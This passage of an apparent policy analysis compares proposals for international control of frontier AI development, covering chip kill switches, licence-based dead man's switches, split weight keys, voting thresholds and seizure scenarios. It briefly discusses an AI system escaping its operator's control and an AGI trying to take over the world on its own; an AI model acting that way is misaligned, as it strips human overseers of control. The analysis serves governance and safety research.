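If ownership follows location, the smaller founders could at most double the remaining time by destroying their chips, and doing so would raise the American share of the project's working chips from 50 to 100 per cent. In a seizure, they would therefore do better to keep their chips, since destroying them would remove the balance that the 1946 consultants relied on. They might still want to destroy them to slow a dangerous run, or if the United States were about to capture them as well.

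If the chips were divided by equity, the United States would nominally own even more of them. But about 28 per cent of the project's chips would be American-owned and located abroad, where the host countries could keep the United States from using them. In an open conflict, the United States would probably be left with only the half on its own territory, as in the first case.

An equal division would give the smaller founders real power over an American run, because they would own almost 78 per cent of the chips in the United States. But they would need a way to destroy those chips against the host's will, using either their own staff inside the building or a device that works from abroad. Such a device would in effect be a kill switch, so the United States would have the same reason to reject it.

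Under national chip ownership, a government needs no new technology to destroy chips in a building on its own territory. It also bears the cost itself, which makes the threat less attractive as a bargaining tactic. But the loss is permanent, so a founder that misjudged the danger could not turn its chips back on, as it might after using a kill switch. Forethought also ties the right to a breach of the agreement, so a founder that feared a dangerous run that complied with the agreement would not clearly have the right to destroy its chips.

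### Remote disabling in 2026

The two obvious ways somebody might stop a data centre from outside are through its power supply and its chips. Cutting the power is difficult, even for the host country. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go to court. In two recent events, backup generators and batteries or other on-site supplies kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

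Colgan and colleagues studied American domestic authority over sites where models are in use, so their findings do not transfer directly to an international project that trains models. A treaty could give the project clearer powers, and its contractor might obey without a court order. But foreign founders would have even less control over an American power supply than American officials do, so they would need a switch in the chips.

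A kill switch could wait for a command to stop, or it could stop the chip unless permission to continue arrives. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, favours the second kind, a dead man's switch, because a stop signal cannot reliably reach chips that are shielded and offline, as they might be after a seizure. In Petrie's design, thousands of small circuits in each chip count down an allowance as the chip works and block operations it needs when the allowance reaches zero. A new licence from whoever authorises the work raises the allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a host could not avoid the need for a licence by restarting the machines.

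Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, which leaves time to restore a broken connection but would also let the host use the chips for that long after a seizure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences for a fixed amount of computation instead. If a run of 10²⁷ operations takes 100,000 chips a little more than nine months, a licence for a tenth of each chip's work would expire after about 29 days, and the run would need ten licences. The founders could stop the run partway through by refusing the next licence.

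With this kind of switch, access would depend on who issues the licences. If each licence needed six founders' signatures, any four founders could stop a run by refusing to sign. If every founder could issue licences alone, the switch would be useless, because the United States could keep renewing its own after a seizure. Petrie does not specify who would issue licences, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats this as an open question. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licences as a pause button for governments or international bodies, but manufacturers would have to build the function into future chips, which would probably require a law or a treaty.

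None of this technology is ready. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates both off-switches in chips and remote disabling as requiring research and development, meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari gives a lower rating, "speculative", to systems that prevent a training run from starting until several parties have signed cryptographically. Splitting a key is an established technique, but there is not yet a computing cluster that reliably blocks training without the signatures.

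Chips that reveal tampering and chips that resist it are also at different stages of development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates chips that reveal tampering, for instance with seals and cameras, as highly feasible and estimates that they need one to five years. They would help to detect the quiet removal of chips, but an open seizure would be obvious without them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate processor that can verify how a chip is used and enforce rules on it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the main difficulties are likely to be designing that processor and the enclosure.

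Ansari cites an estimate that a related technology, on-chip metering of computation, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. If work started in December 2026, it would finish between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. A joint project might not need to wait that long, since it would need the new chips only in its own data centres. But it could not add them to machines it had already bought, and Forethought would like the project's large training runs to start fairly soon.

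The chip controls that companies use in 2026 only show where chips are. Nvidia's tracking tool covers more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. On 30 November the company announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use the tool so that the US Commerce Department can audit them. The proposed Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and notify the government of suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

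The act would not let anyone disable diverted chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster has announced a stricter bill for next year, under which advanced processors would have to verify a licence before going online. If an American agency issued those licences, the United States could gain the power to block chips in the other founders' data centres years before they had the same power over chips in its own.

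### Where the safeguards contradict the votes

The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix reserves half of the compute for the United States but mentions neither the kill switches nor the split weights. A treaty based on it would have to add them and reconcile them with the voting rules. The American majority can decide to continue a run, but unlocking the weights depends on the number of founders, so the two rules often give opposite results.

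| Who wants to resume a run | Do they win the vote? | Can they unlock the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | Yes | No |
| The United States and four other founders | Yes | No |
| The United States and five other founders | Yes | Yes |
| Six founders without the United States | No | Yes |
| Every member except the United States | No | Yes |

The kill switches raise a similar problem. The United States could normally block enforcement, so if turning off a seized data centre counts as enforcement, the other founders would have to break the treaty to defend it. Refusing to unlock the weights might also be a breach, since members promise to abide by the project's agreements and the majority might have agreed to resume development.

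Some of these problems would be easy to fix. Starting and continuing a run could count as major decisions, as the smaller founders might ask. If the main text's condition applied, the voting rule would then match the rule for unlocking the model weights, and four founders could refuse both their approval and their shares of the key without breaking any rule. The treaty could also allow the switches to be used without a further vote after certain clear events, such as the expulsion of foreign inspectors.

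### The safeguards in the four test situations

Suppose most members want to stop and the United States wants to continue. The others would lose the vote, but they could still stop the run with the kill switches if the threshold for using them allowed it. The split key would help them only when the project next had to unlock the weights. In both cases they would be using a safeguard against seizure to overturn a vote the United States had won under the rules, and it would probably treat this as a breach. If Japan were the host and the United States wanted to stop, the other founders could lawfully order a halt and then use the safeguards to enforce it by disabling the Japanese site.

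If the United States wants to stop and most members want to continue, it can order a halt with its own votes. But the safeguards that protect the other members from an American seizure would also help them defy the order. They would have half of the compute, and six of them could unlock an encrypted copy of the weights without American help. They could then continue at no more than half speed, and probably more slowly because of the distances between their sites. If each founder could use the kill switches alone, the United States could prevent this by disabling the foreign data centres. If the threshold were two or more founders, it would need allies.

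How much the United States would gain by seizing the machines depends largely on timing. If it seized them between runs, while all the weights were locked, and the chips stopped when their licences ran out, it would get unusable equipment, though it could still train a new model on chips that its companies owned. If it seized them while an advanced model was in use, it might get working weights, which it could move to those companies' data centres, where the project would have no kill switches. Disabling the project's chips would then slow the United States down without depriving it of the model. Because the United States has so much compute of its own, protecting weights in use may matter more than any kill switch.

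If each founder had its own access to the kill switches, a smaller founder such as Canada could halt development alone and at once. Under the rule for the weights, Canada would need three other founders to join its refusal. The United States would not have to be one of them, although Canada would need US support to win a vote. If the founders instead owned the chips in their own data centres, Canada could destroy its 6.25 per cent of the total, which would delay a run with three months left by about six days.

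## A compute authority whose member states can also halt development themselves

Intelsat for AGI would give its founders kill switches, but founders who used them against the wishes of the American majority would probably break the treaty. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, which one person posted on an online forum in 2026, would make such an intervention lawful. An international organisation would hold most of the world's frontier compute, and a minority of its member states, or in extreme cases a single state, could switch that compute off over the organisation's objections.

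The strategy is a draft that has had no formal review. It is a 16-page summary of a longer report that is still open for comments. Its author asks readers to point out mistakes and is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. Still, it spreads the right to halt more widely than the plans modelled on CERN and Intelsat do.

### Deterrence by threatening to disable AI projects

The draft extends an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They consider how a state would react if a rival came close to superintelligence. If the rival lost control of its system, the state would be in danger along with everyone else. If the rival kept control, it might develop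 weapons that could overcome even a nuclear deterrent.

Either way the state's survival is at stake, so it has a reason to disable the rival's project before the rival finishes it. A rival that expects this has a reason not to attempt the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the AI superpowers are already in it.

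The nuclear comparison is only partly apt. Hendrycks and Khoja explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to act beforehand. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves.

States would have to maintain the standoff. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an understanding that nobody will fortify AI data centres, similar to the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could feel safe enough to strike first. States would also have to make clear what they would respond to, and distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve consumers. They could get this information by spying or through agreed inspections, and could disable a project by acting alone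 or by using "joint off-switches". The paper mentions these switches once and does not specify who would hold them or how many holders would have to agree.

Under MAIM, each great power can stop its rivals, but nobody has a right to halt development. There is no procedure for deciding when to stop a rival or when work may resume, and a state too weak to threaten a superpower has no say. But Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a right to halt would achieve much without the ability to stop rivals. They expect states to break any treaty on pausing AI that isn't backed by force, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause.

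The forum draft tries to provide both a compute authority and a way for member states to halt development themselves. This departs from its source. Hendrycks and colleagues classify an international consortium, such as a CERN for AI, as a variant of the "monopoly strategy", which they reject. They prefer that several responsible states keep their own advanced AI and deter one another. Eventually, in a period of growth and détente, they would accept a slow recursion, in which AI develops better AI, under multilateral supervision. The forum draft proposes multilateral control much sooner.

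### The compute organisation

The International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather the chips for training and running advanced AI in one or very few secure facilities. It would start with the largest existing data centres and might merge them later. AI research using more than a set amount of compute could take place only in facilities it supervises. The author acknowledges MAGIC as a forerunner of this monopoly.

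The author argues for concentration partly because governments are bad at finding secret programmes. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a weapons network of about 40,000 people, roughly ten times as large as Western intelligence had estimated before defectors described it. Advanced chips come from very few factories, so an organisation could track them from there to an approved site. Monitoring what many governments do with their own chips would be harder.

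As under MAGIC, the limit on outside research would have to keep falling. The author estimates that better methods let developers get roughly ten times as much from the same hardware each year. At that rate, a limit starting at Forethought's 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to MAGIC's 10²⁴ within three years to keep excluding the same capabilities. The organisation would therefore control more and more ordinary research, even if its members never voted to extend its powers.

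The organisation could itself use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as developing safe systems and defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Members would use its models for approved tasks, under quotas that better reflect population and need than the present distribution of chips. As the situation stabilised, members would regain control of more of the compute used to run models.

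### What the Coal and Steel Community could decide without its members

The draft would initially organise this body like the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries under common rules. The author admires how quickly it was set up. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed it in May 1950, the six governments signed the treaty eleven months later, and its institutions were working by August 1952.

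The Community's executive, the High Authority, had nine members who took no instructions from governments and decided by majority vote. It did not need the states' approval to tax coal and steel production at up to 1 per cent, fine companies, or forbid cartels and mergers. A Council of national ministers had to consent to certain other decisions. An assembly of parliamentarians could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote.

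Under Article 58 of the treaty, the High Authority needed the Council's assent to impose production quotas across an industry in a "manifest crisis". In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up at the mines, it asked for that assent and the Council refused. If the High Authority failed to act, the Council could order it to impose quotas, but only if all six ministers agreed.

This is the closest the Community came to a right to halt, and it would be a poor rule for AI. An executive alarmed by a training run would need the consent of governments that wanted the results, while governments alarmed by the executive would have to agree unanimously to impose a halt. The forum draft would instead let a "sufficiently large minority" of member states impose a pause against the organisation's wishes, though the organisation would also coordinate one itself if it could not make its systems safe. The author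 likens the minority's power to the Council's power to constrain the High Authority, but the Council's most relevant power was to keep production going.

The draft does not settle whether the executive could pause its own work without the states' consent. An organisation copied closely from the Community could need a vote to stop. Since its leaders would be closest to the machines, a better rule would let them stop a run at once and require the members' consent to resume it.

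The High Authority owned no mines and had no police. It relied on national authorities to collect its fines, and needed two thirds of the Council to impose sanctions on a state that broke the treaty. The compute organisation would control the machines themselves, which would give it an advantage over a member that only uses them from abroad, but much less of one over a state that hosts them.

### Two routes to a halt

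The organisation could act against a member by withdrawing what it supplies, or the member states could act themselves. The draft sets a different threshold for each measure.

| Measure | Who could take it | Support needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting a member's access to the best models | The organisation | A smaller share of members for mild measures |
| Reducing a member's access to compute in general | The organisation | A broader consensus |
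| Pausing AI development | Member states, even against the organisation | A "sufficiently large minority" |
| Using the collective off-switches | Member states | About 30 per cent of members, possibly more than 50 |
| Disabling a facility by force | A state with the military means, in extreme cases | None |

The organisation would use its own measures if, for example, a member refused inspections or misused a model. These measures depend on the member wanting what the organisation provides. The author accepts that they become irrelevant if a state keeps the hardware on its territory, and gives the member states their own powers partly for that reason.

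The threshold for using the off-switches is deliberately low. With 20 members, any six could stop the machines, so a dangerous project could continue only if at least 15 members supported it or stayed silent. Under Forethought's voting rules, the United States could protect a run with its own votes alone.

The draft does not specify whether each state's vote would count equally. If all votes were equal, the 27 members of the European Union, voting together, could stop the world's AI development on their own in any organisation with up to 90 members, because they would have at least 30 per cent of the votes. If votes were instead weighted by population, India and China together would have well over 30 per cent in an organisation that included every country.

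The draft also has no rule for restarting. If the same 30 per cent could use the switches again the next day, the project could resume only when more than 70 per cent of the members were willing to let it. Such a strict rule is defensible if the danger is extinction, but harder to defend if the dispute is about the budget.

The organisation's facilities would run finished models as well as train new ones, so switching off a whole facility might cut off factories and hospitals in every member state from the models they use. Members would hesitate to do that over an ambiguous test result. Separate controls for training and for running models would make it much easier to order a halt to training, but that would not stop a model already in use, which could also be the source of the danger.

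### Whether two sets of powers prevent seizure and tyranny

The author claims that the arrangement would still work if a single state or the organisation itself tried to abuse its position, because no actor could shield a project from both the organisation and the member states.

The draft's safeguard against a host state is to make the facilities easy to disable. It proposes remote shutdown, off-switches on the chips and mechanisms for destroying major clusters, installed in advance. The facilities would be far from cities, so that an attack on them would harm fewer people. The draft does not specify the host countries or who would guard the sites. If the organisation began with the largest existing data centres, many of its sites would probably be in the United States.

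If the switches worked, a host that seized a facility would get useless machines. But with only one or two facilities, the other members might have no working machines either. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants relied on a balance between sites in several countries, which the draft would give up. A seizure could end frontier development for everybody. Cautious members would accept that more easily than members whose economies ran on the organisation's models.

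Ansari found that such switches do not yet exist, even as working prototypes. Until engineers build them, the members could rely only on military force and the organisation's power to withdraw access, which does not work against a host. The draft also does not divide the keys to the model weights among the members, so a host might copy the weights before anyone used a switch. The author expects an AI running outside the monitored sites to have far less compute than the organisation. This would limit what a host could do with a copied model, but only if the organisation's machines were still running.

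The organisation's leaders would serve fixed terms, national authorities would oversee their work continuously, and a parliamentary body could dismiss them. If these checks failed, the collective switches would be the next defence. These might also fail if the organisation installed and maintained them, because leaders planning to stay in power could disable them first. The draft would be stronger if member states held the switches and the chips needed regular permission from several states to keep working, as in Petrie's design.

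Military force is the only power in the draft that depends on neither the organisation nor a vote, but few countries could use it against a distant data centre. The other members would have to rely on a great power to protect them from the organisation. If the main facility were in the United States and an American government had taken control of the organisation, even the great powers might not dare to attack.

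The organisation would also develop military technology that favours defence over attack and share it with its members, which could undermine this last resort. If a host used that technology to protect a facility, the other states could no longer credibly threaten to disable it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that strong defences can destabilise deterrence, so they want data centres to stay vulnerable. The draft would need an explicit exception for the organisation's own sites, and the host would have to respect it.

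Letting both the compute authority and its member states halt development would make seizure and tyranny harder. The protection is weakest when a powerful host state and the organisation's leaders are allied, which is also when it matters most.

### False alarms

Hendrycks and Khoja report that Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues fear that states could attack prematurely because of poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the same danger would exist in any race for superintelligence, and that inspections and agreed warnings would reduce it.

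The forum draft has a better answer, because members would share an organisation that continuously monitors the machines. But even good information can be ambiguous, and the draft deliberately sets a low threshold that allows some false alarms. Suppose 20 members assess a run independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of voting to switch it off if it is safe and a 50 per cent chance if it is dangerous. With six votes needed, they would stop a safe run 20 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 98 per cent of the time. With eleven needed, they would almost never stop a safe run, but they would stop a dangerous one only 41 per cent of the time.

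These probabilities are invented, but they show why the choice between 30 per cent and more than 50 is important. The author leaves that choice open. A low threshold makes sense if members can restart a run with little loss after a mistake. It makes much less sense for the destruction mechanisms, but the draft sets no separate threshold for them.

### Escalation

A state that disabled another's data centre by force might start a war. The author replies that states would use force only after milder measures had failed, and never automatically. Each step would test the other state's intentions and give it another chance to cooperate. The author also notes that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response, and argues that a nuclear-armed state such as France would face even less risk of one.

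The comparison with Ukraine is weak evidence. Those strikes came during a war that Russia had started, and the US government might see a peacetime attack on an American AI facility very differently. The author's own argument also suggests that restraint is less likely, because if advanced AI is important enough for one state to risk war to destroy it, another may risk war to keep it.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a more general reason to expect escalation. It argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, since developers can go back to an earlier saved copy, and that a delay may not deter a government that expects either to dominate the world or to be dominated. Rivals would then have to threaten things other than AI, and deterrence would shift from preventing the project to punishing the country, which MIRI considers much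 more dangerous.

Rehman and colleagues add that a state that halts its programme under threat loses about as much as it would if a rival disabled the programme, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat can still push a state towards less risky methods, and that protecting a project against attack would use money that could have gone to research. Under the forum draft, a state that gave up its own project would also gain access to the organisation's models, which gives it another reason to halt, but only if it trusts the organisation to keep supplying them.

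### A threshold that everyone can recognise

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford objects that MAIM lacks a red line as clear as the one in nuclear deterrence, a nuclear attack. MIRI makes a similar objection to the line that Hendrycks has proposed, fully automated AI research. A developer could approach it in small steps, none of which would clearly justify a response. By the time the developer had clearly crossed the line, there might be little time left to act.

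Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. The argument works for an attack that nobody wants to attempt, but it is less convincing for AI research, where companies have strong commercial reasons to go as close to the line as they can.

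MIRI would move the threshold for intervention to something easier to observe, such as the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The forum draft in effect does this too, because once most frontier chips were in a few approved places, a large cluster anywhere else would be a violation, whatever its owners said it was for. This is probably the draft's best improvement on MAIM. It would not help with a dangerous run inside the approved facilities, where members would still have to judge the model itself.

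### Halting for advantage, and pressure to join

A group of members with 30 per cent of the votes might threaten a halt to get larger quotas of compute or a share in some new technology. The author replies that the threshold is high enough to stop a handful of states from abusing the switches, and that sharing the benefits would make such conflicts rarer. But states would still have reason to fight over the quotas, and poorer countries could easily make up 30 per cent of the members. A halt called for this purpose would stop development for reasons unrelated to safety, though some people would consider it a fair correction to the power of rich countries. The treaty could require the states using a switch to publish their evidence, and could let a halt expire unless they renewed it.

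Creating the organisation would also involve coercion. The author wants France, Britain and other European states to announce in advance that they would apply increasing pressure if others developed AI outside a joint framework beyond certain thresholds, which would be left deliberately ambiguous. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay the author cites, defends such pressure as a way to overcome barriers to mutual benefit rather than to extract concessions. The author concedes that efforts to sway opinion in other countries could look like foreign interference and harden resistance.

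At that stage, the draft would have none of the organisation's advantages. MIRI describes the problem as circular because states would need inspections to know when to carry out a threat, but could not obtain the inspections without a credible threat. The author guesses that France would not start applying this kind of pressure until AI systems had automated a substantial part of AI research. By then a rival might be close to the capabilities the organisation is supposed to control.

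### The draft in the four test situations

If most members wanted to stop and the host wanted to continue, the host would be outvoted under any threshold the author suggests, and the members could lawfully use the switches without its help. If the host had tampered with the switches, the members could stop it only by force. If the technology worked, the draft would handle this situation better than the plans modelled on CERN and Intelsat, because the same states would have both the right and the means to halt development.

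A host that wanted to halt development against the majority's wishes could look for enough allies to reach 30 per cent. It could also cut the power and claim the draft's exception for states acting alone in extreme cases. The exception is meant for distant states using force, but a host could use it far more easily. The organisation could respond by restricting the host's access to its models, though the power cut might already have shut them down. The other members could continue only if the organisation had a second facility in another country.

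If the host seized the facility, the outcome would depend on whether the members' shutdown signals reached the machines before the host could isolate them, unless the chips needed regular permission to keep working. The host might still take the weights, but it would need chips outside the system to use them. If the members had to destroy the facility, they would stop the host but lose the project.

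No member except the host could use the collective switches alone, unless the organisation had three or fewer members or gave one of them an unusually large vote. In a group of 20, Canada would have to convince five others, far fewer than an ordinary majority would require. That seems a reasonable compromise between heeding warnings and preventing blackmail. France, unlike Canada, has the military means to act alone. The draft intends such action for extreme cases, but the state taking it would also decide whether the case was extreme.

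## Projects that leave the right to halt with governments and regulators outside them

The forum draft would give foreign governments a lawful way to switch off a project they do not host, but two proposals by academics mostly would not. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would leave AGI to companies with shareholders from many countries and have the host government regulate them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, would have the United States build frontier AI with its allies and the large technology companies, while regulators, inspectors and chip suppliers set the conditions. Under either plan, the host government could halt a training run, and its foreign partners would usually have to persuade it to do so.

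### Companies with shareholders from many countries

Bostrom's model, open global investment (OGI), stays close to the status quo. One or more companies would develop AGI, and private investors, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. In the fullest version, the US government helps a single American company, AGI Corp, gain a large lead through subsidies and rules that impede its competitors. Foreign governments, even rivals of the United States, could also invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20 per cent per country.

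Bostrom prefers his open global investment model to a treaty project such as Intelsat for AGI, partly because company law already exists and investors have the money. He is not strongly committed to the model and presents it mainly so that people can compare it with other proposals. He intends it only for the period before full superintelligence.

The main danger he sees from the host state is expropriation, in which the government takes over the company or most of its profits. His first protection is wide shareholding. Multinationals that build expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors, who then have their own money to defend. Similarly, influential Americans and foreigners who owned shares in AGI Corp would lose money if it were nationalised, so they could be expected to oppose nationalisation.

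Stronger corporate governance would help less directly. The board would meet more often than usual and have more resources for internal oversight, and charities with a mission to benefit humanity would ideally own a significant part of the company. Bostrom expects that people who felt left out might resent AGI Corp, which would make the company a tempting political target. Its directors would therefore have a business reason to provide some public goods, such as free tools.

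The company could also keep data centres and model weights abroad, so that the United States could not seize everything at once. American leaders would pledge not to nationalise the company, ideally in laws and treaties.

### What property rights protect

Bostrom argues that American law protects property better than it protects treaties. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to follow due process and pay just compensation when it takes property, and foreign owners can sue. A treaty partner has no such remedy in American courts if Congress later passes a law that contradicts the treaty. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would continue to cooperate fully on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology.

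But the Fifth Amendment mainly sets the terms on which the government may take property. Bostrom also gives the example of the Black hills of South Dakota, which the United States guaranteed to the Sioux in 1868. Its army seized them in 1876–77 after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. Compensation might satisfy a foreign government that had bought shares in AGI Corp for the dividends. A government that had bought them to influence dangerous training runs would be in the same position as the Sioux, because the money would not restore its influence.

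The protections against expropriation could also make a halt harder. Shareholders would lose money if the government either took the company or stopped its training, so they would lobby against both. Bostrom expects that an AGI company might avoid an outright shutdown by raising the fear of Chinese competition. Investors might also argue in court that a halt lasting several years had taken their property without compensation. Bostrom wants the government to give up its power to nationalise the company but keep its power to stop development, and a long halt would test whether the courts can separate the two.

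### Who could halt AGI Corp

The company's managers could stop a run on their own authority, as OpenAI's managers did in 2026, and the board could replace managers who refused to stop it. A single AGI company would be freer to stop than one of several competitors, but Bostrom takes no position on which arrangement is better overall.

Bostrom writes that the US government could "even shut down development of more advanced models" at the company until they met certain safety and security standards. No other country would have to agree, and the government could decide alone when the standards had been met.

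A government or regulator outside the project might still act too slowly. Bostrom doubts that ordinary rule-making could keep up with rapid progress in AI, and compares it to running a military campaign by issuing regulations. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, government representatives inside the company, or a board that monitors it continuously. An on-site official with the authority to stop a run would remove much of the delay, but Bostrom doesn't say whether these representatives would have that authority.

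### What a foreign state could do with its shares

Shareholders do not normally vote on how a company runs its laboratory. They elect the directors, so a foreign state that wanted a halt would need enough votes to change the board. The number of votes its money could buy would depend on the type of share.

Bostrom illustrates the possibilities with three classes of shares. All carry a right to profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone might be able to buy Class A shares. Classes B and C could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with Class C going to founders and other key parties. Suppose the company issues the three classes in the following proportions.

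| Class | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 7.5% |
| B | 10% | 8.4% |
| C | 1% | 84.1% |

A state that owned a fifth of the company, all of it in Class A shares, would have 1.7 per cent of the votes. With one vote per share, it would have 20 per cent, and three states at that limit could choose the board together. The proportions in the table are invented, and Bostrom would ideally spread both votes and profits widely. But founders who want outside money without outside control would have a reason to prefer a share structure like the one in the table.

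The host could reduce foreign influence further. According to Bostrom, the American committee that reviews foreign investment can already block purchases on security grounds, cap foreign ownership, and restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. If the US government treated AGI Corp like a defence contractor, foreign shareholders might be unable to learn that a dangerous run was under way or to vote out the directors who had approved it.

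A company can also issue a "golden share", which lets its holder veto specified kinds of decision. Bostrom mentions a government-held golden share in a footnote as a form of soft nationalisation. He does not suggest that several foreign governments hold one jointly, but if they did, and it carried a veto over larger training runs, they would have an actual right to halt.

Without such a share, foreign governments would have to rely mostly on indirect methods. They could regulate AGI Corp's products at home or bar them from their markets. If the company's charter committed it to a public benefit, they could sue in American courts for neglecting that mission. They could also put diplomatic pressure on the United States or invoke any international agreements it had signed. As a last resort, if the United States broke its promises, a state could seize a company data centre on its territory.

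In an appendix, Bostrom adds an optional kill switch. Each of several countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. No country could stop the data centres alone, but two thirds of the countries might be able to. With nine countries, for example, the data centres would need at least four messages to keep running, so six countries could stop them by withholding their messages.

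Bostrom proposes the switch for investors whose contractual rights the United States has violated, not as a safety measure. Six governments worried about safety could still use it to halt development, and the United States might refuse to install it for that reason. Like the dead man's switch that Petrie favours, it depends on hardware that engineers have yet to build.

### A reader's question about takeovers

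In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a reader objected that the model seemed to let companies do as they liked. The reader found nothing in it to deal with a company that tried to take over the world with its AGI, or with an AGI that tried to do so on its own.

Bostrom replied that the government would still regulate the companies, and might form a partnership with them, rather than run a project itself or hand it to an international body. He wrote that every model carries the danger of an AGI acting on its own, and that OGI doesn't particularly address it. But OGI has two points at which an AI can be stopped, while a government project has only one. Under OGI, the company can decide that an AI is too risky to develop or deploy, and the host government can forbid it. The host could also closely watch a company that seeks power, and people inside a government laboratory might try to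 seize power too.

The second veto is an advantage if the company and the government judge independently. If each had a 70 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous run, the run would get past both 9 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent if only one of them had a veto. The advantage shrinks if the government owns shares in the company, depends on it for weapons, or believes the same warnings about China. In the worst case, the company's leaders and the host government would seek power together, and neither would want to use its veto. Everyone else would then depend on the optional switches and on whatever data centres the company had abroad.

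Another reader doubted that the model would work in China, where property rights are weaker and the ruling party interferes more in companies. Bostrom answered that a Chinese version would by definition give foreign investors reasonably reliable assurances, so the objection made that version less likely rather than less attractive. His answer is fair as a matter of definition, but it means the model has little to offer in a country whose courts cannot restrain its government.

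Bostrom agreed with a critic that someone who wants AGI stopped completely should presumably not choose OGI. The model is meant for a world in which development continues and regulators decide whether a particular company must halt.

### Belfield's regulator and inspectorate

Belfield wrote his paper in September 2024 and posted it in 2025. It covers four institutions that could develop gradually and support one another. He assumes that AI progress will continue to depend mainly on more compute, and accepts that his plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training across distant sites changed this.

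The first institution Belfield proposes is a national regulator. At first, companies would only notify it before a frontier training run. Later they might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually get approval in advance. A run should not go ahead unless the developer could assure the regulator that the risk was low enough. Independent testers could examine the model during the run. To find undeclared runs, auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a slow response might mean that a chip was being used for secret training. Belfield wants the authorities to halt runs that break the rules.

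The threshold for this scrutiny was then 10²⁶ operations, and Belfield expects governments to raise it over time so that it still covers only a few systems. He wanted to build on an American regime that rested partly on an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A change of administration may therefore end the authority to stop a run.

The second institution is an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would set standards, monitor whether projects comply with them, and help more countries benefit from AI. Belfield gives it no power to order a halt. It could find that a country's rules or a particular data centre did not meet its standards, but others would have to act on the finding. It would also have a duty to promote frontier AI, which might make it reluctant to warn of danger.

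Belfield expects the agency to develop slowly from cooperation between national AI safety institutes. The IAEA took more than a decade after its founding to adopt its model agreement on inspections, in the early 1970s. Companies that fear for their trade secrets might also resist inspections, so he suggests limiting inspections to the largest clusters and to checks such as whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment on randomly chosen chips.

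### A joint project in which the United States decides

Belfield's third institution is an agreement on chips. The fourth is the joint project, a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and companies such as Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet and OpenAI. He compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, which the United States led and whose costs its allies shared.

The project's clusters would be in the United States, protected by the American security services. Belfield considers giving each member one vote, requiring consensus, or tying votes to contributions, but expects the United States to reject all of these because they risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. The US government would more likely make the decisions itself after notifying or consulting its partners. Allies could object or leave, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called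 voice and exit.

Belfield argues that this would still restrain the United States. Allies and companies would demand information before they invested, so American leaders would have to discuss the evidence with people who could say no to them. The project would also have to keep most participants more or less content or risk losing their money, researchers and equipment. He roughly ranks an allied project as safer and less prone to misuse than a private or purely national one, but the hardest of the three to bring about.

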